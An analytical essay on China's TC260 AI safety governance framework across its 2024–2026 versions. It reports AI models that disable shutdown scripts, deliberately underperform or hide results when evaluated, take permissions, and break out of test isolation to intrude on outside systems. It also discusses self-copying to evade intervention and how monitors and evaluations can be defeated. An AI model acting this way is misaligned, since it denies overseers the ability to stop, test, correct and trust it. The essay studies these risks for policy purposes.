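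Every AI system should have a stop switch, but the switch is least useful against a system that conceals its aims. Nobody presses it because nothing seems wrong, and the agent stays below the circuit breaker's limits as long as it behaves. The developer would need to find the problem earlier, by testing the model or examining its internal workings. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy with fire, focusing more on building codes, which keep fires from starting, than on fire escapes.

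Using the switch can also harm people who depend on the system. In *专家：AI安全治理如何解决“一键关停”悖论*, a report for the financial outlet Caixin, Xu (徐, 2026) quotes an expert who favors the approach of aviation safety. The expert considers a perfectly harmless model impossible and recommends focusing more on how well the whole system recovers after an accident. This is good advice for failures that end, as an air crash does, but it does not help with a loss of control that nobody can end.

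### The grading scheme

In 2024 TC260 only proposed that China grade AI systems, but the 2025 version includes a method for grading their risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists three factors for grading: the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of application. The five risk levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious, and they are meant to match the strictness of safety measures to the risk. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and note that the drafters want the regulators of each sector to adapt it.

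Suppose a company sells an agent that forecasts demand for electricity, schedules power stations and sends switching orders to substations, and suppose most of the country's grid operators use it. An energy regulator could apply the factors to the agent, and then to the same underlying model in two other settings:

| Setting | Application scenario | Level of intelligence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
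| Running power grids across the country | Critical infrastructure | High | Very large |
| Drafting letters in one small office | Minor | High | Very small |
| In the developer's laboratory, before release | None yet | High | None yet |

The grid agent scores high on everything, so the regulator would presumably grade it as major or extremely serious. That seems right, because a mistake could black out several provinces, whether the cause was a bug, an attacker or a misaligned model. The letter-writing assistant would get a low grade, which also seems reasonable for ordinary faults, since a bad letter does little harm.

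The scheme works poorly for models still in the laboratory, because two of its three factors describe how people use a system, and nobody is using these models yet. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July 2026, for example, would have scored close to zero for scale. The remaining factor, level of intelligence, measures what a model can do rather than what it tends to do, so two equally capable models would get the same score even if one had learned to mislead its testers.

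A regulator could avoid part of this problem by grading the planned use. The developer of the grid agent would have to state the scenario and expected scale before connecting it, and would face strict requirements from the start. This would protect the grid, but it wouldn't cover a model that causes trouble during development or one whose developer registers a modest use. The planned national standard seems likely to keep the same focus on use, since its title, as SESEC gives it, refers to classification and grading methods for AI *application*.

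The level of intelligence could become a stronger test if regulators tied it to specific abilities. Under a similar proposal from Zhang and colleagues, developers would announce which dangerous abilities they will test for, what result counts as crossing a threshold, and what protections they will then apply. They would repeat the tests at set intervals. In the grid example, the developer would check whether the model can copy itself or disable monitoring before connecting it to anything, and apply the promised protections if it can. Zhang and colleagues argue that this fits the first two phases of China's existing emergency system, prevention and early warning, and want regulators to make such policies compulsory. A model that deliberately performed badly on the tests could still go undetected. Even so, the tests would assess the model itself before release, which two of the three factors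 in version 2.0 cannot do.

### How much changed

Hong Yanqing regarded the extreme risks as one of the most important updates in version 2.0. In the explainer that Sheehan and Singer translate, Hong wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations, such as AI that helps make weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. The first is misuse, so Hong's claim is only partly about loss of control. Hong also slightly overstates what was new, since both dangers were already in the 2024 list. The 2025 drafters gave them more space and added a principle.

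Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, went further in a commentary on the CAC's official website. According to Jiang, Wang saw a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Publishing the commentary suggests that the CAC was comfortable with this reading, though not that it shared it. Wang also described the aim as protecting national security and social stability, the state's usual concerns, along with humanity's long-term survival.

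Wang's reading describes the new principle better than it describes Chinese policy as a whole, because what officials did next doesn't suggest that human control had become the core aim. A week after the release, TC260 issued guidelines for AI emergencies that, according to AI Safety in China, don't mention loss of control. CAICT later ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority, and in the 2026 framework TC260 still described promoting innovation and development as the first priority.

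Other summaries of version 2.0 barely mention loss of control. SESEC named the risk classes and the grading scheme as the most significant changes and did not mention loss of control. Wen Yuheng, the law scholar whom 杭州网 quotes, mentioned the derivative risks to employment and ethics, and the principles for trustworthy AI. Standards specialists look for what companies will have to implement, and may have found little to report about loss of control.

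Geopolitechs was more interested in the document's form. It called version 1.0 a "declaration" and version 2.0 an "operational manual", with more than thirty measures arranged by stage of a system's life. These include rollback to earlier versions during development, checks on third-party tools before deployment, and logging while the system runs. Several would help with loss of control, though they are not specific to it. For example, logs can help operators notice odd behaviour, and rollback lets them restore an earlier version. The contrast between the two versions is a little overstated, because version 1.0 already had technical measures and guidelines for developers and users. According to Geopolitechs, the CAC would want a manual because annual updates let it keep its influence without issuing new binding law, which it had not hurried to do after its rules on generative AI.

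Sheehan and Singer take a middle position that fits the evidence best. They think the attention to open models, weapons and loss of human control is a real attempt to consider large-scale risks early. They also expect content control to remain prominent, and judge that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

### Who the document is for

That judgement depends partly on whether the framework was written for Chinese companies and ministries or for foreign governments. A principle about human survival commits China to very little if the document is mainly diplomacy, but companies may eventually have to act on it if the document is a plan for domestic standards.

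There are good reasons to suspect a diplomatic motive. The drafters wanted version 1.0 to carry out a diplomatic initiative and build consensus among governments, and TC260 also published both versions in English. Geopolitechs notes that version 2.0 calls for work on global rules through the United Nations, the G20, BRICS and other bodies. Lin presents the whole document as a guideline for global collaboration, but an English-language article in the state press would probably do that anyway.

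Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the main audience is domestic. TC260 released the text at a Chinese cybersecurity event a week before the United Nations General Assembly, and China used the UN meetings to promote a different initiative on spreading AI through the economy. The first version had also led to domestic standards within a year. Geopolitechs indirectly supports their conclusion, since it expected a new international organisation to speak for China abroad while the CAC kept to its domestic system.

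Their case is convincing for the document as a whole but weaker for loss of control, because the finished standards they cite cover labelling. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2025 text also calls for more consensus on addressing loss of control collaboratively, which could be meant for other governments as much as for Chinese developers.

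## The 2026 version: deception and escape as faults of current models

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 in Jinan, at the opening ceremony of that year's cybersecurity week. The 2025 version had tied loss of control to a future leap in intelligence. Version 3.0 still lists escape from human control among AI's wider effects on society, but it adds an entry to the technical faults of models, alongside invented facts, for models that deceive evaluators, take resources without permission and refuse instructions.

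The change follows a year in which, according to TC260's preface, models became better at planning long tasks and agents became better at using tools and working across applications, so that AI moved from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". Wen Yuheng, the AI law scholar whom state television interviewed, dates this shift to the end of 2025. According to 杭州网, Wen said this was why version 3.0 pays more attention to agents.

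### Item 2.1.1(d)

The new entry is titled 行为偏离预期, "behaviour deviating from expectations". TC260 wrote that, to complete a task or reach a goal, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get round safety protections. It may even actively deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

The entry is the last of four on model safety. The others cover invented facts, unreliable safety mechanisms and injection attacks, in which someone hides malicious commands in a model's input. Developers already treat invented facts as a defect to measure and reduce, and the framework now classifies deception the same way. Classifying deception as an inherent risk also affects who has to deal with it. The emergency controls of 2024 fell to users in key sectors and could not affect a model still in training. Inherent risks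 fall under section 3.1, which contains safeguards against faults in the technology itself, and developers are best placed to apply those.

Most of the entry fits the definition of misalignment. Developers don't want a model to deceive its testers or take permissions it wasn't given, and unlike misuse, neither behaviour requires a malicious user.

"Expectations" is looser than "what the developers intended", though, because TC260 did not specify whose expectations count. Developers often train chatbots to refuse users' instructions, such as a request to explain how to make a nerve agent. TC260 can't have meant to list such refusals as a fault, since its entry on injection attacks treats getting past a model's guardrails as a danger. But the entry that lists "refusing instructions" has no criterion for separating safe refusals from defiance, which anyone testing models for this fault would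 need.

TC260 also explained why a model might behave this way. In 2024 the only hint of a reason was self-awareness, but the 2026 explanation doesn't depend on it. For example, if a company tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, the agent might delete the tests that fail. It would be pursuing the company's goal rather than one of its own, but by means nobody wanted. A more capable agent might use an administrator's password for the same reason.

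A harder case is a model that acquired its own aim in training, such as avoiding further changes to itself, and behaves well only while testers are watching. The entry could cover this model too, because the Chinese phrase 为完成任务或者目标, "to complete tasks or goals", does not specify who set the goals. One would expect such a model to deceive evaluators and hide its abilities. Still, the entry does not mention models having aims of their own, and the simpler reading is that it describes a system that takes its assigned task too far.

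Item 2.1.1(b), on unreliable safety mechanisms, gives a possible cause. TC260 wrote there that a model with insufficient safety alignment during training cannot internalise safety rules effectively. These rules could include rules about content, and TC260 did not explicitly connect the two entries.

Insufficient alignment would explain only part of the problem. The developer of the coding agent may have rewarded it for passing tests, and so taught it by mistake that nothing else matters. More safety training would have to compete with that lesson, while changing the reward would address the cause. An engineer who took item 2.1.1(b) as a full diagnosis might add the training and leave the reward unchanged.

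The same item compares the weaknesses of closed and open models. Developers of closed models design the safety mechanisms alone, so outsiders find it hard to inspect or audit the rules. With open models, anyone may remove or weaken the mechanisms, and the developer cannot send a repair to every copy. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them. TC260 acknowledged that the same openness lets users strip out the safety training. According to a longer transcript on 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site, Wen's interviewer said that version 3.0 also lists prohibited acts for people who download and use open-source models. Such prohibitions would help against users who deliberately remove safeguards, but much less against a flaw that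 nobody noticed before release.

Neither item 2.1.1(d) nor the box that follows it contains the word 失控 ("loss of control"). Anyone who searched the Chinese text for that word would find the passage on a malfunctioning warehouse robot but miss the one on models that deceive their testers.

### The cases in Box 1

In a box below the entry, TC260 describes three kinds of "unintended autonomous behaviour" (非预期自主行为). It attributes them to industry reports and names no company or model, but published incidents closely match all three.

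In the first, a user told a model to shut down its service, and the model changed or disabled the shutdown script and continued its task. Palisade Research, a US group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published similar tests in 2025, in which OpenAI models sabotaged a script meant to turn them off.

In the second, models discovered that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Similarly, Apollo Research reported in 2024 that some models deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after learning that a high score would lead the developer to remove that ability.

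In the third, models trying to get better test scores used weaknesses in the test environment to break out of isolation and intrude into real outside systems. This is almost certainly the OpenAI incident of July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations and had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full risk. The models got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had instructed them to target.

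The motive in Box 1, a better test score, fits item 2.1.1(d), which describes a model breaking rules for the sake of its task. Such a model has little in common with the self-aware machine of the 2024 scenario.

The United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI later described the same event in its first thematic brief. According to Sina's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), the panel reported that the agent broke out of its isolation, deceived evaluators and tried to cover up its cheating. The Chinese committee had picked out much the same behaviour in version 3.0, a week before the brief came out on 21 September, so the committee cannot have copied the panel.

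OpenAI disclosed the intrusion in July, which left TC260 less than two months to write about it. TC260 could have waited for the next annual version, so the speed suggests that the drafters considered the intrusion important. A formal standard would probably have had to wait for a later version.

TC260 was cautious about how common the behaviour is. For the first two cases it wrote 个别模型, "individual models", a phrase Chinese officials often use for exceptions. The published cases come from tests, and OpenAI had lowered the safeguards in its own evaluations. The cases are good evidence that current models can behave this way under some conditions, but only weak evidence of how often they do so in ordinary use. The Hugging Face intrusion is the strongest case, because the agents reached another company's real systems.

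The drafters concluded that, as models become more autonomous, such behaviour could defeat safety constraints, evade human intervention and lead to abuse of system permissions. They also said it challenges the validity of safety evaluation, which matters for Chinese policy because it relies on testing before and after release. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told 央广网 that evaluators should keep changing the content, scope and scenarios of their tests as the technology develops. Changing the questions would catch a model that had memorised the answers, but not necessarily one that can recognise when it is being tested. Evaluators would therefore also need realistic scenarios and some way to examine what the model is doing internally.

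### Autonomous cyberattacks

TC260 also put part of the problem under application risks. Section 2.2.3, on cybersecurity threats, separates misuse from misalignment much more clearly than the 2024 list, which included cyberattacks only as something people use AI to do.

Item 2.2.3(a) covers misuse. People with little skill can now launch complex attacks by typing commands in ordinary language, and they may even build autonomous attack weapons that spread. Item 2.2.3(b) covers defence, since protection that depends on fixed rules and known samples may stop working against attacks that adapt. Item 2.2.3(c) covers an agent that is given a legitimate task but breaks a rule, forms its own intention to attack and carries out the attack without help. TC260 said that in serious cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

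"Forms the intention" is strong wording for a cybersecurity committee, and an engineer might instead describe the attack as one more step in the agent's plan. For example, an agent that needs a file on a server it cannot enter may break in because that looks like an efficient next step. Nobody asked for the attack, so keeping criminals from using the agent would not prevent it.

The second box explains how flawed reasoning leads to a real attack. Operators give an agent network access and permission to run programs and change files. TC260 wrote that if the limits on the model's behaviour, the isolation of its environment and the live monitoring are all too weak, abnormal reasoning can turn directly into real operations. For example, the agent may log in to another company's server before anybody reads its reasoning.

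TC260 added that advanced models had repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks. This is consistent with earlier public reports of more than one incident. Three weeks before TC260 released version 3.0, *AI 智能体失控风险* (Fang 方, 2026), an article for the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer, discussed a test that Anthropic recorded in April and the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. Its title uses the term 失控 ("loss of control").

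The safeguards in Box 2 are close to those OpenAI wants to strengthen after its own incident: alignment, monitoring, security and incident response. Box 2 lists monitoring, isolation and limits on behaviour, and TC260's governance principles include emergency response. OpenAI also groups the Hugging Face intrusion with "other misaligned model activity", so it and TC260 classify the event in nearly the same way, although TC260 does not use the word "misaligned".

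The cyberattack in Box 1 probably explains why misalignment became urgent for TC260, but not everything the drafters wrote about it. The committee's full name refers to cybersecurity, and its members are familiar with server break-ins. As with weapons in 2024, the drafters may have written most readily about a danger they already knew how to handle. But the other two cases in Box 1 involve a model that ignores a shutdown command and one that hides its abilities. Neither model has attacked anyone, and the only reason to list these cases is that people need to be able to stop and test their systems.

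### Agents and the people responsible for them

Version 3.0 has a separate section on agents, 2.2.1, with four entries:

- Identity and permissions: an attacker steals an agent's credentials or impersonates it, or an operator gives it more access than it needs.
- Reasoning and planning: the agent misunderstands what the user wants, drifts from its course, or follows a goal that an attacker has substituted.
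- Calling tools: the services and plug-ins that the agent uses return poisoned data or have themselves come under an attacker's control.
- Memory: the agent keeps things it should forget, remembers them wrongly, or stores false information that somebody planted.

Most of these are security problems or operator mistakes rather than misalignment. For example, a careless manager might give an expenses agent access to the whole payroll, and the agent might change someone's salary by mistake. TC260 would class this under identity and permissions, and the company could prevent it by granting less access. If the agent had only the access it needed but found a payroll password in an old email and used it, that would fall under item 2.1.1(d). Granting less access would still limit the damage, but the company would also need to know why the agent used a password that nobody had given it. Only the developer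 could correct that behavior in training.

The distinction is harder to draw in an actual investigation. An agent that departs from its task may have misunderstood its instructions, been misled by a malicious web page or picked up the behavior in training, and the logs may look much the same in each case. To find out which explanation is right, a company would have to rerun the task without the malicious page or with clearer instructions.

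Wen considered the separate treatment of agents and of embodied AI (robots and other machines with a physical body) a structural change in governance. According to Wen, governments used to deal with things that people did in the real world and then carried over into cyberspace, whereas agents carry effects from cyberspace into the physical world. That explains why TC260 listed robots next to agents, though an agent can do serious harm without any physical effect, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

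Regulators had already begun to treat agents as a separate subject. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the guidelines that the CAC and two other agencies issued in May 2026. TC260 then included an appendix called "Agentic AI risk management framework" in version 3.0. The appendix is nine pages long in Chinese, while the technical countermeasures for all the risks in the document take up six. Length is a crude measure of priority, but here it supports what Wen said about the focus of the revision.

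Principle 1.3 of TC260's framework calls for model and algorithm developers, service providers and system users to each have clear safety duties. The guidelines in chapter 5 follow a similar order, covering research and development first, then building and deploying applications, then running them, and finally the people who use them.

The second division is between institutions. 央广网 reports that government departments should improve the rules, the standards system, and monitoring and assessment. Companies carry the main responsibility and should build safety requirements into every step from a product's design to its withdrawal. Industry bodies have a supporting role, which Tang Ning, an executive director of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, described as publishing case collections, passing on incident notices and drafting group standards.

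The developer would have to do most of the useful work on a misaligned model, because a hospital or bank that buys an agent cannot retrain the model inside it. The buyer can restrict the agent's permissions, monitor it and switch it off. A sensible division of responsibility would therefore require the developer to tell buyers about any deception or resistance to shutdown found in its tests. Without this information, a buyer might rely on the same safeguard that the model had evaded in the laboratory.

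### Self-improvement and catastrophic risk

In the preface, TC260 also wrote that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. The committee called for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of AI development could exceed human prediction and control.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. A company might use a model to write training code, design experiments and choose which results to pursue. If each generation shortens the time needed to build the next, developers have less time to test each model and depend more on the judgement of the model they are supposed to be testing.

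Recursive improvement is one explanation for the "sudden leap" of 2025, which the earlier drafters did not explain. TC260 also wrote 已显现, "has already shown", so it treated the trend as present and only the loss of control as uncertain. In Box 1 people fail to stop a particular model, whereas in the preface they may fail to steer the development of the technology as a whole. That could happen without any model disobeying, if competing companies each moved a little faster than they could safely manage.

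"Attention and vigilance" is a mild demand, however, and the preface assigns no tasks. Thorbecke (2026), in the opinion column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, quotes the English phrase "self-accelerating trend" and considers the English version clearly aimed at Western audiences. The passage would certainly interest foreign governments, but TC260 had also published the first two versions in English, so the existence of a translation is weak evidence of this one's purpose.

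The introduction to the governance principles is a clearer sign of diplomacy. In it, TC260 called for active study of shared norms to deal with catastrophic AI risks (灾难性风险). This commits China to studying norms that others would also accept. The introduction does not define "catastrophic", so the term could cover an engineered pandemic or a collapse of the financial system as easily as a loss of control. The call appears in the same long sentence as the promotion of innovation, which is the first priority.

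Principle 1.4 calls for the World AI Cooperation Organization and similar platforms to play a full part in this international work, and expresses hope for an early global governance framework with broad consensus. Version 2.0 had referred to the United Nations, the G20 and BRICS, according to Geopolitechs.

Principle 1.5, on preventing loss of control, is more concrete in the 2026 version, which calls for stronger prevention of "prominent risks such as loss of control over agents' behaviour". Here 失控 ("loss of control") clearly refers to AI systems that act, and "prominent" (突出) describes a risk that already needs attention. The principle also calls on China to develop laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times.

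The principle also no longer mentions human survival. In Lin's summary, the 2025 version called for avoiding uncontrollable risks to human survival and development. The 2026 version mentions human survival in principle 1.1, last in a list of interests that also includes national security and the rights of the public. Principle 1.5 now deals with agents, and its sentence on human control also covers preventing misuse. Someone mainly worried about extinction could see this as a retreat. But a company that runs agents can act on a principle about agents more easily than on one about the survival of humanity, and I expect regulators will also find it easier to turn into a standard.

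### Self-replication and power-seeking in three versions

The 2024 scenario combined several dangers in one sentence. Version 3.0 lists gathering resources as a separate model fault. Its introduction to the list of risks still mentions AI escaping human control, which it classes as a derivative risk.

| Version | Place | Tense | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Application risk, under ethics | "In the future" | Emergency controls in key sectors |
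| 2.0 (2025) | Derivative risk | Future, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Circuit breakers and one-click control |
| 3.0 (2026), taking permissions and resources | Inherent risk, under model safety | "May", with reported cases in a box | Safeguards against inherent risks (section 3.1) |
| 3.0 (2026), escaping human control | Derivative risk | "May even" happen | Safeguards against derivative risks (section 3.3) |

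Splitting the scenario makes it easier to test. An evaluator can give an agent a task and limited computing power, leave an unguarded password within reach and record whether the agent uses it. The evaluator does not need to decide whether the agent is self-aware, and using the password would count as a fault under item 2.1.1(d) even if the agent did no harm.

Self-copying did not move with the other behaviours. Item 2.1.1(d) covers outside resources and system permissions but not self-copying, although the Shanghai AI Laboratory had already published a test of it in 2025. The omission may be accidental, since an agent that copies itself to another server without permission has also taken a resource without permission. A separate mention would still have been useful, because self-copying defeats a stop switch, whereas an agent that has only taken extra computing power is still running where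 its operator can find it.

The division also weakens the link between small acts and the large danger. The 2024 sentence, for all its faults, made that link by describing a system that gathers resources and may end up competing for control. Under the 2026 version, a developer could correct the behaviour in item 2.1.1(d) as an ordinary defect, one model at a time, and leave the derivative risk to the government. TC260 partly restores the link in Box 1 by explaining that such behaviour can undermine human intervention.

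### Thresholds, deadlines and reporting

Principle 1.2 keeps the three grading factors of version 2.0, two of which describe how people use a system. Those two fit the new entry badly because, according to Box 1, a model can be dangerous during its evaluation, before it has any customers.

Item 2.1.1(d) does not set a threshold either. If a model resisted shutdown in three of a thousand test runs, its developer could regard this as a rare fault and release the model, or as proof that the model will resist under the right conditions and hold it back. Both decisions would be consistent with the entry. A usable threshold would have to state the test, the number of runs and the result that stops a release, and be strict for agents that can reach critical infrastructure.

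The five principles contain no deadlines, including for the monitoring, warning and emergency response systems that Principle 1.5 calls for. That is normal for a document of this kind, which TC260 revises every year, and it leaves the timetable to the agencies that write binding rules.

The framework has no legal force, so it cannot create a duty to report incidents, and this limits what TC260 can know. TC260 attributed the cases in Box 1 to industry reports, and the ones that can be identified come from US companies and from research groups that chose to publish their findings. A Chinese developer whose agent broke out of a test environment could say nothing about it without breaching any binding requirement in the framework. Tang Ning has proposed that industry bodies pass incident notices to customers and security firms, but this would help only if the developer had reported the incident.

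In the English version of the interview, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen argued that safety measures should become stricter or looser with the risks that appear during innovation. This is a reasonable way to avoid burdening harmless products, but it depends on somebody seeing the risks as they appear, and in a laboratory usually only the developer can.

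## What officials and scholars say about the risk

Xi Jinping said at least three times in 2026 that people must keep control of AI. Ministers and diplomats talked mostly about other dangers, such as foreign spies, cyberattacks and an arms race. These statements are better evidence of the leadership's priorities than technical standards are, because a standards committee could write about models that deceive their testers without any senior official caring about the subject. However, a speech commits its speaker to less than a rule would.

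### Xi Jinping on human control

In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the authorities should pay close attention to both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI, and that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times. "Intrinsic" and "derivative" look like the framework's names for classes of risk, so Xi or a speechwriter was probably using TC260's vocabulary. Two months later, TC260 listed deception as an inherent risk and escape from human control as a derivative one. The newspaper did not report any remarks by Xi on application risks, the class that contains misuse, but it included only a few phrases of the speech.

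Principle 1.5 of version 3.0, on keeping AI under human control at all times, has almost the same wording, and TC260 may have taken it from Xi. But Hong Yanqing's 2025 commentary also called for keeping AI firmly under human control, so the idea was already circulating.

Xi then raised the point with President Trump twice, at the White House and in Shenzhen, where Trump was attending a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The state news agency Xinhua covered the two meetings in *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) and *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

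| Occasion in 2026 | Xi's words on control | Danger he named alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, July | AI should "always remain under human control" | Intrinsic and derivative risks |
| White House, 24 September | Both sides should "maintain human control over AI technologies" | "Misuse and abuse" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Both countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | "Safety risks" |

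Xi's demand hardly changed between September and November, but he described the danger differently. In September he proposed that the two governments work together against misuse, which they could do by pursuing criminals, without examining how any model behaves. Stan's report for the technology site The Next Web, *‘Always under human control’* (2026), also identifies misuse and abuse as the substance of Xi's offer. In November Xi spoke of "safety risks", a term broad enough to include a misaligned model. The change may not mean much, because Xinhua's November report gave AI only one sentence, between passages on telecom fraud and Taiwan.

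None of the three statements explains how AI might leave human control. Xi's phrase covers a model resisting its operators, a ministry handing over too many decisions, and a criminal stealing a model. TC260 explains the causes much better. Xi's phrase adds authority, because Chinese officials can cite the leader's words when they ask for money, staff or a new rule. But he attached no remedy to it, and it doesn't require anyone to act.

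### Ministers, diplomats and the party press

Foreign Ministry officials had chances to develop the theme at the United Nations. In August Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. In September Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. Both statements, as The Straits Times reports them, are about what governments should do. Sun Lei's advice would help a general about to deploy an unreliable system, but less so if the system had passed its tests by concealing how it behaves, because the general would see no reason for caution.

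Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, made the fullest ministerial statement in an article dated 13 September. He warned that advanced US models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises his other warnings. Chen said hostile forces use generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply, which he called a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He also said that AI lets attackers find software flaws faster and with less skill, and that foreign intelligence agencies collect secrets with web crawlers and profiling. According to Chen, careless Chinese users leak sensitive data by typing it into foreign products, and other countries'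 export restrictions hold back Chinese technology.

Nearly every danger on this list comes from a human adversary. The exceptions are careless users and AI outpacing laws, ethical standards and governance. China Daily's summary doesn't mention AI escaping human control, though it may have left things out, and one would expect an intelligence minister to write about spies. The CAC, which also guided the framework, published Chen's article in its magazine one day before version 3.0 came out. Chen warned about countries and organisations using an OpenAI model to attack China's infrastructure, whereas TC260 warned about models that had attacked an outside company without being told to.

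Some of Chen's remedies would still help with misalignment. He called for a supervision platform that monitors risks and gives early warning, and for specific laws on AI research and development as well as use. A regulator that could monitor development would be better able to learn that a model had resisted shutdown, even if the government had built the platform to catch foreign spies.

Anthropic's researchers warned that increasingly powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction, and the company called for AI development to slow down. The Global Times, a tabloid under the Communist Party's main newspaper, attacked the call as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

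Somebody in Beijing could oppose a slowdown because they suspect that a US company wants to freeze the race while it is ahead, and still believe that AI might escape control. TC260 seems to hold a similar pair of views, since in version 3.0 it worries that AI's speed could exceed human control and also puts innovation first. But the reaction suggests that the party press would give up little for safety, because the Global Times treated the proposal as a hostile act even though slower development would leave more time to test each model. One newspaper's editorial line isn't government policy, so this is only moderate evidence of what Chinese leaders would do if Washington proposed a slowdown that bound both sides.

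### What the US and China agreed

*What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, noted that neither side's account of the May 2026 summit in Beijing explicitly mentioned technology competition. By September, the US and Chinese governments were announcing a dialogue on AI.

In preparatory talks between economic officials, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has AI in its headline but only one sentence on the subject, after three paragraphs on trade.

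At the summit that followed, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The agreed points don't include human control, although Xi had raised it with Trump two days earlier. China may not have pressed for it, or the United States may not have wanted it. But the Chinese statement was only a page long and gave little detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, so the omission may mean little.

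The White House published its own version. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), an Axios article, reports that the two sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Xinhua's English notice uses "artificial intelligence". The American term makes the talks sound as if they are about machines that surpass humans, but they cover all kinds of AI.

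Berkowitz also pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. If a Chinese model escaped from a test in Hangzhou and began running on servers in Ohio, Beijing would have a strong reason to call, because Washington might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the Chinese state. If the same model had only deceived its testers, a call would be much less likely, because the damage would have stayed inside one company. The channel could therefore limit the consequences of an escape, but earlier deception that could have served as a warning would probably go unreported.

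Shared testing would come earlier in the sequence. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described plans for the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises them as sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Two governments could exchange tests for shutdown resistance without revealing much sensitive information. Tests for hacking ability are more sensitive because they show which attacks the government sharing them considers possible.

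Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported the same contrast between them at the September summit.

The next day, Bessent announced a more definite agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters report). He worded the commitment in two ways, one stronger than the other. The stronger version requires human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing a single target. The weaker version is that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement, which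 would probably not cover a single drone strike.

Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention a military agreement. It includes Xi's general call for human control. Bessent may have been describing that call in military terms, or China may have left the commitment out of its account. Even if China made the commitment, it concerns how much armed forces delegate to machines. Delegating too much is one way to lose control, and a rule against it is worth having, but such a rule would not cover a model that escapes from a company's laboratory.

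Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. Both he and Chen Yixin, in his article, described the rival country's models as the threat and gave much less attention to what their own countries' models might do unasked.

### Chinese scholars

Some senior Chinese scientists have gone much further than the officials. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article published in *Science* in May 2024, warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, led the article with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, were among the co-authors.

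They described two routes by which this could happen. In the first, developers train a system with a reward signal that usually fails to capture everything they want, so the system learns to meet the stated goal without doing what they intended. Training data also never covers every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the system may pursue an undesirable goal. Once it has such a goal, it could win people's trust, acquire resources and influence important decision-makers. It might also copy itself across server networks to avoid human intervention. In the second route, companies, governments and armed forces hand over important roles to AI systems because the systems are more efficient, without any AI scheming to gain control.

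TC260 published version 1.0 of the framework four months later. Its sentence on loss of control also describes AI acquiring resources and copying itself, but it mentions self-awareness instead of a faulty reward signal. The resemblance doesn't prove that the drafters had read the article, since both ideas were common by then. But they could have used its clear account of misalignment, which three Tsinghua professors helped write, and they left out the explanation. TC260 did not write until 2026 that a model might break rules to complete a task.

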